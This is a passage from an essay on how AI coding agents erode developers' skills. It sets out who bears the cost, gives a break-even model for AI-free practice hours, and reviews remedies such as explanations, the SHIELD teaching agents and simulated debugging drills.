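When developers delegate work to AI, their employer benefits at once because features ship sooner. The loss of skill comes later and falls partly on the developers. Economists distinguish general skills, which are useful to many employers, from knowledge that is useful to only one. Debugging is a general skill. If a developer loses it and can't pass the next company's unaided coding test, the harm falls on the developer rather than on the employer who got the features early. Codebase knowledge is of little use anywhere else, so its loss falls mainly on the current employer, who has a clear reason to protect it.

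The worker's loss may be smaller than this suggests. If the compiler argument is right, employers will stop testing for unaided skill, and Ben will lose no pay. He may also have learned to direct agents, which is useful elsewhere. But there is some sign that deep experience is becoming more valuable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in The Decoder's *Returns on intuition* that the company is hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater". A developer who lets that experience fade could lose a lot, although Clark's intuition may not be the same thing as unaided debugging.

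Employers have a reason to do too little to maintain these skills, because trained people can leave. Suppose a firm loses 92 hours of output by having developers practise without AI for a year, then saves 60 hours in each of the next two years and nothing after that. The total saving of 120 hours exceeds the loss. But if 30% of developers leave each year, the firm can expect to keep only 60 × 0.7 + 60 × 0.49, or about 71 hours. The other 49 go to the employers who hire the people who left. The firm would rationally decline, although developers and employers as a group would be better off with the practice.

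If every firm reasons this way, each will try to hire skilled people whom other firms have trained. In the conference talk *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, Allan (2026) warns that reliance on AI may leave the industry short of engineers who can oversee it. Economists would usually expect workers to accept lower wages or use their own time to get general training. That works poorly here because, as with Ana and Ben, the employer and the developer may both fail to notice that the skill is fading.

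### When does practice without AI pay for itself?

A firm that wants to protect skill could reserve four hours a week for work without AI. The cost depends on how much less people produce in those hours:

yearly cost = hours per week × weeks × (1 − output without AI ÷ output with AI)

If developers work without AI for four hours a week and produce half as much in that time, each loses the equivalent of 4 × 46 × 0.5 = 92 hours of work over a 46-week year. The firm recovers this time only if the skill preserved saves at least 92 hours. If a developer who has kept in practice resolves a serious fault 20 hours sooner than one who hasn't, it would take 4.6 such faults a year. Faults that an agent can fix just as fast don't count.

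The assumption of half the output matters a lot, and the evidence on it varies widely. *Vibe Coding* contrasts field experiments, in which developers with AI completed 26% more tasks a week, with METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers by 19%.

| Output without AI, relative to output with it | Cost of four hours a week | Serious faults needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| 119% (METR's early-2025 trial) | Saves 35 hours | None |
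| 79% (field experiments) | 38 hours | 1.9 |
| 50% (the example) | 92 hours | 4.6 |
| 20% (if agents make people five times as productive) | 147 hours | 7.4 |

Today's agents are much better than the tools in either set of experiments, so the first two rows probably underestimate how much developers lose by working without AI. However, counts of finished tasks leave out the work they create for other people. *Vibe Coding* also cites figures from development teams whose time spent on code review rose by 441%. The review's own untested conjecture is that AI speeds up work on new code but helps much less with old, complicated programs. If so, firms would lose the least by scheduling the AI-free hours on old code.

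Most developers may not meet even 4.6 faults a year that agents can't handle and that a skilled developer would fix 20 hours faster. A team can break even with fewer faults if only some members practise. If all eight practise, they give up 736 hours and need about 37 such faults to break even. If only the two who handle emergencies practise, the team gives up 184 hours and needs about nine. This works for emergency debugging, because the two can be called in, but less well for review, because each developer has to judge what their own agents produce.

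Practice also looks worse than it is if a firm judges it too early. In the pessimistic version of the practice model, a weekly afternoon that raises practice from 30% to 50% of its old level leaves a developer only 0.04 ahead after a year, but 0.20 ahead eventually. A firm that evaluated the scheme after one year would see the full cost and about a fifth of the eventual benefit. The calculation also counts only developers' time. A long failure could cost the shop far more than 20 hours of someone's salary in money paid out twice and lost customers, and preventing one such failure might justify the whole scheme.

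### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The easiest remedy to try is having AI explain before it writes code. In the Trio trial, people who asked for explanations scored well on the quiz, but they had chosen to work that way. The high-school mathematics experiment is better evidence that hints protect learning, because the researchers decided which students got them. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) lists several versions of the idea for programming, such as making learners explain a solution before they can accept the AI's code. All of this concerns people who are learning. An expert who already understands the explanation may get little from it, and nobody has shown that explanations slow the loss of an established skill.

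Mehra and colleagues object that such methods interrupt people at every step. Their alternative, SHIELD, uses a set of AI agents to watch a coding agent and teach the developer in the background. In their example, a payment program keeps retrying failed messages at fixed intervals, and a coding agent fixes it by making it wait longer after each failure, with some random variation. SHIELD reads the coding agent's reasoning and checks its own record of what the developer knows. If it finds a likely gap, it leaves a question about the fix for the developer to answer when convenient. If the answer is weak, SHIELD gives a short lesson and asks a second question.

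This could help Ben learn how his refund service copes with a slow bank, so it is a promising defence against impaired skill formation and lost codebase knowledge. It is less clearly a defence against deskilling. SHIELD initially treats any concept in developers' own code as known, so it would miss the things an expert once knew and has since forgotten. Answering questions about a repair also gives no practice at finding the fault. Mehra and colleagues built a prototype and showed it to colleagues at Accenture, the consulting firm where they work, but had not yet run a user study.

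Scheduling time to work without AI tools is the most direct way to address the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Skill-decay research supports this, because even occasional practice slowed the loss of accuracy. But no trial has measured how many hours a developer would need, so four hours a week is only a guess.

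Bainbridge's advice on simulators also applies to debugging drills. People can learn to recognise some faults from static pictures, but they need a dynamic simulator for faults that develop over time. A drill on the refund service should therefore run a copy of it while payments arrive and the bank slows down, instead of handing the developer a finished error log. Because nobody can rehearse an unforeseen failure, drills should teach general strategies for narrowing down a cause. Firms should also keep planted faults out of the agents' real output. Bainbridge warned that operators would lose trust in a system that was made to fail more often to keep them alert.

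Developers may resist working without AI, as many did in METR's second study. By contrast, Bainbridge describes an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The operators were keeping up a skill they expected to need, and they were also bored. Developers who would rather not practise on routine features might be more willing to work by hand on problems that agents handle badly, where unaided work also costs the firm least.
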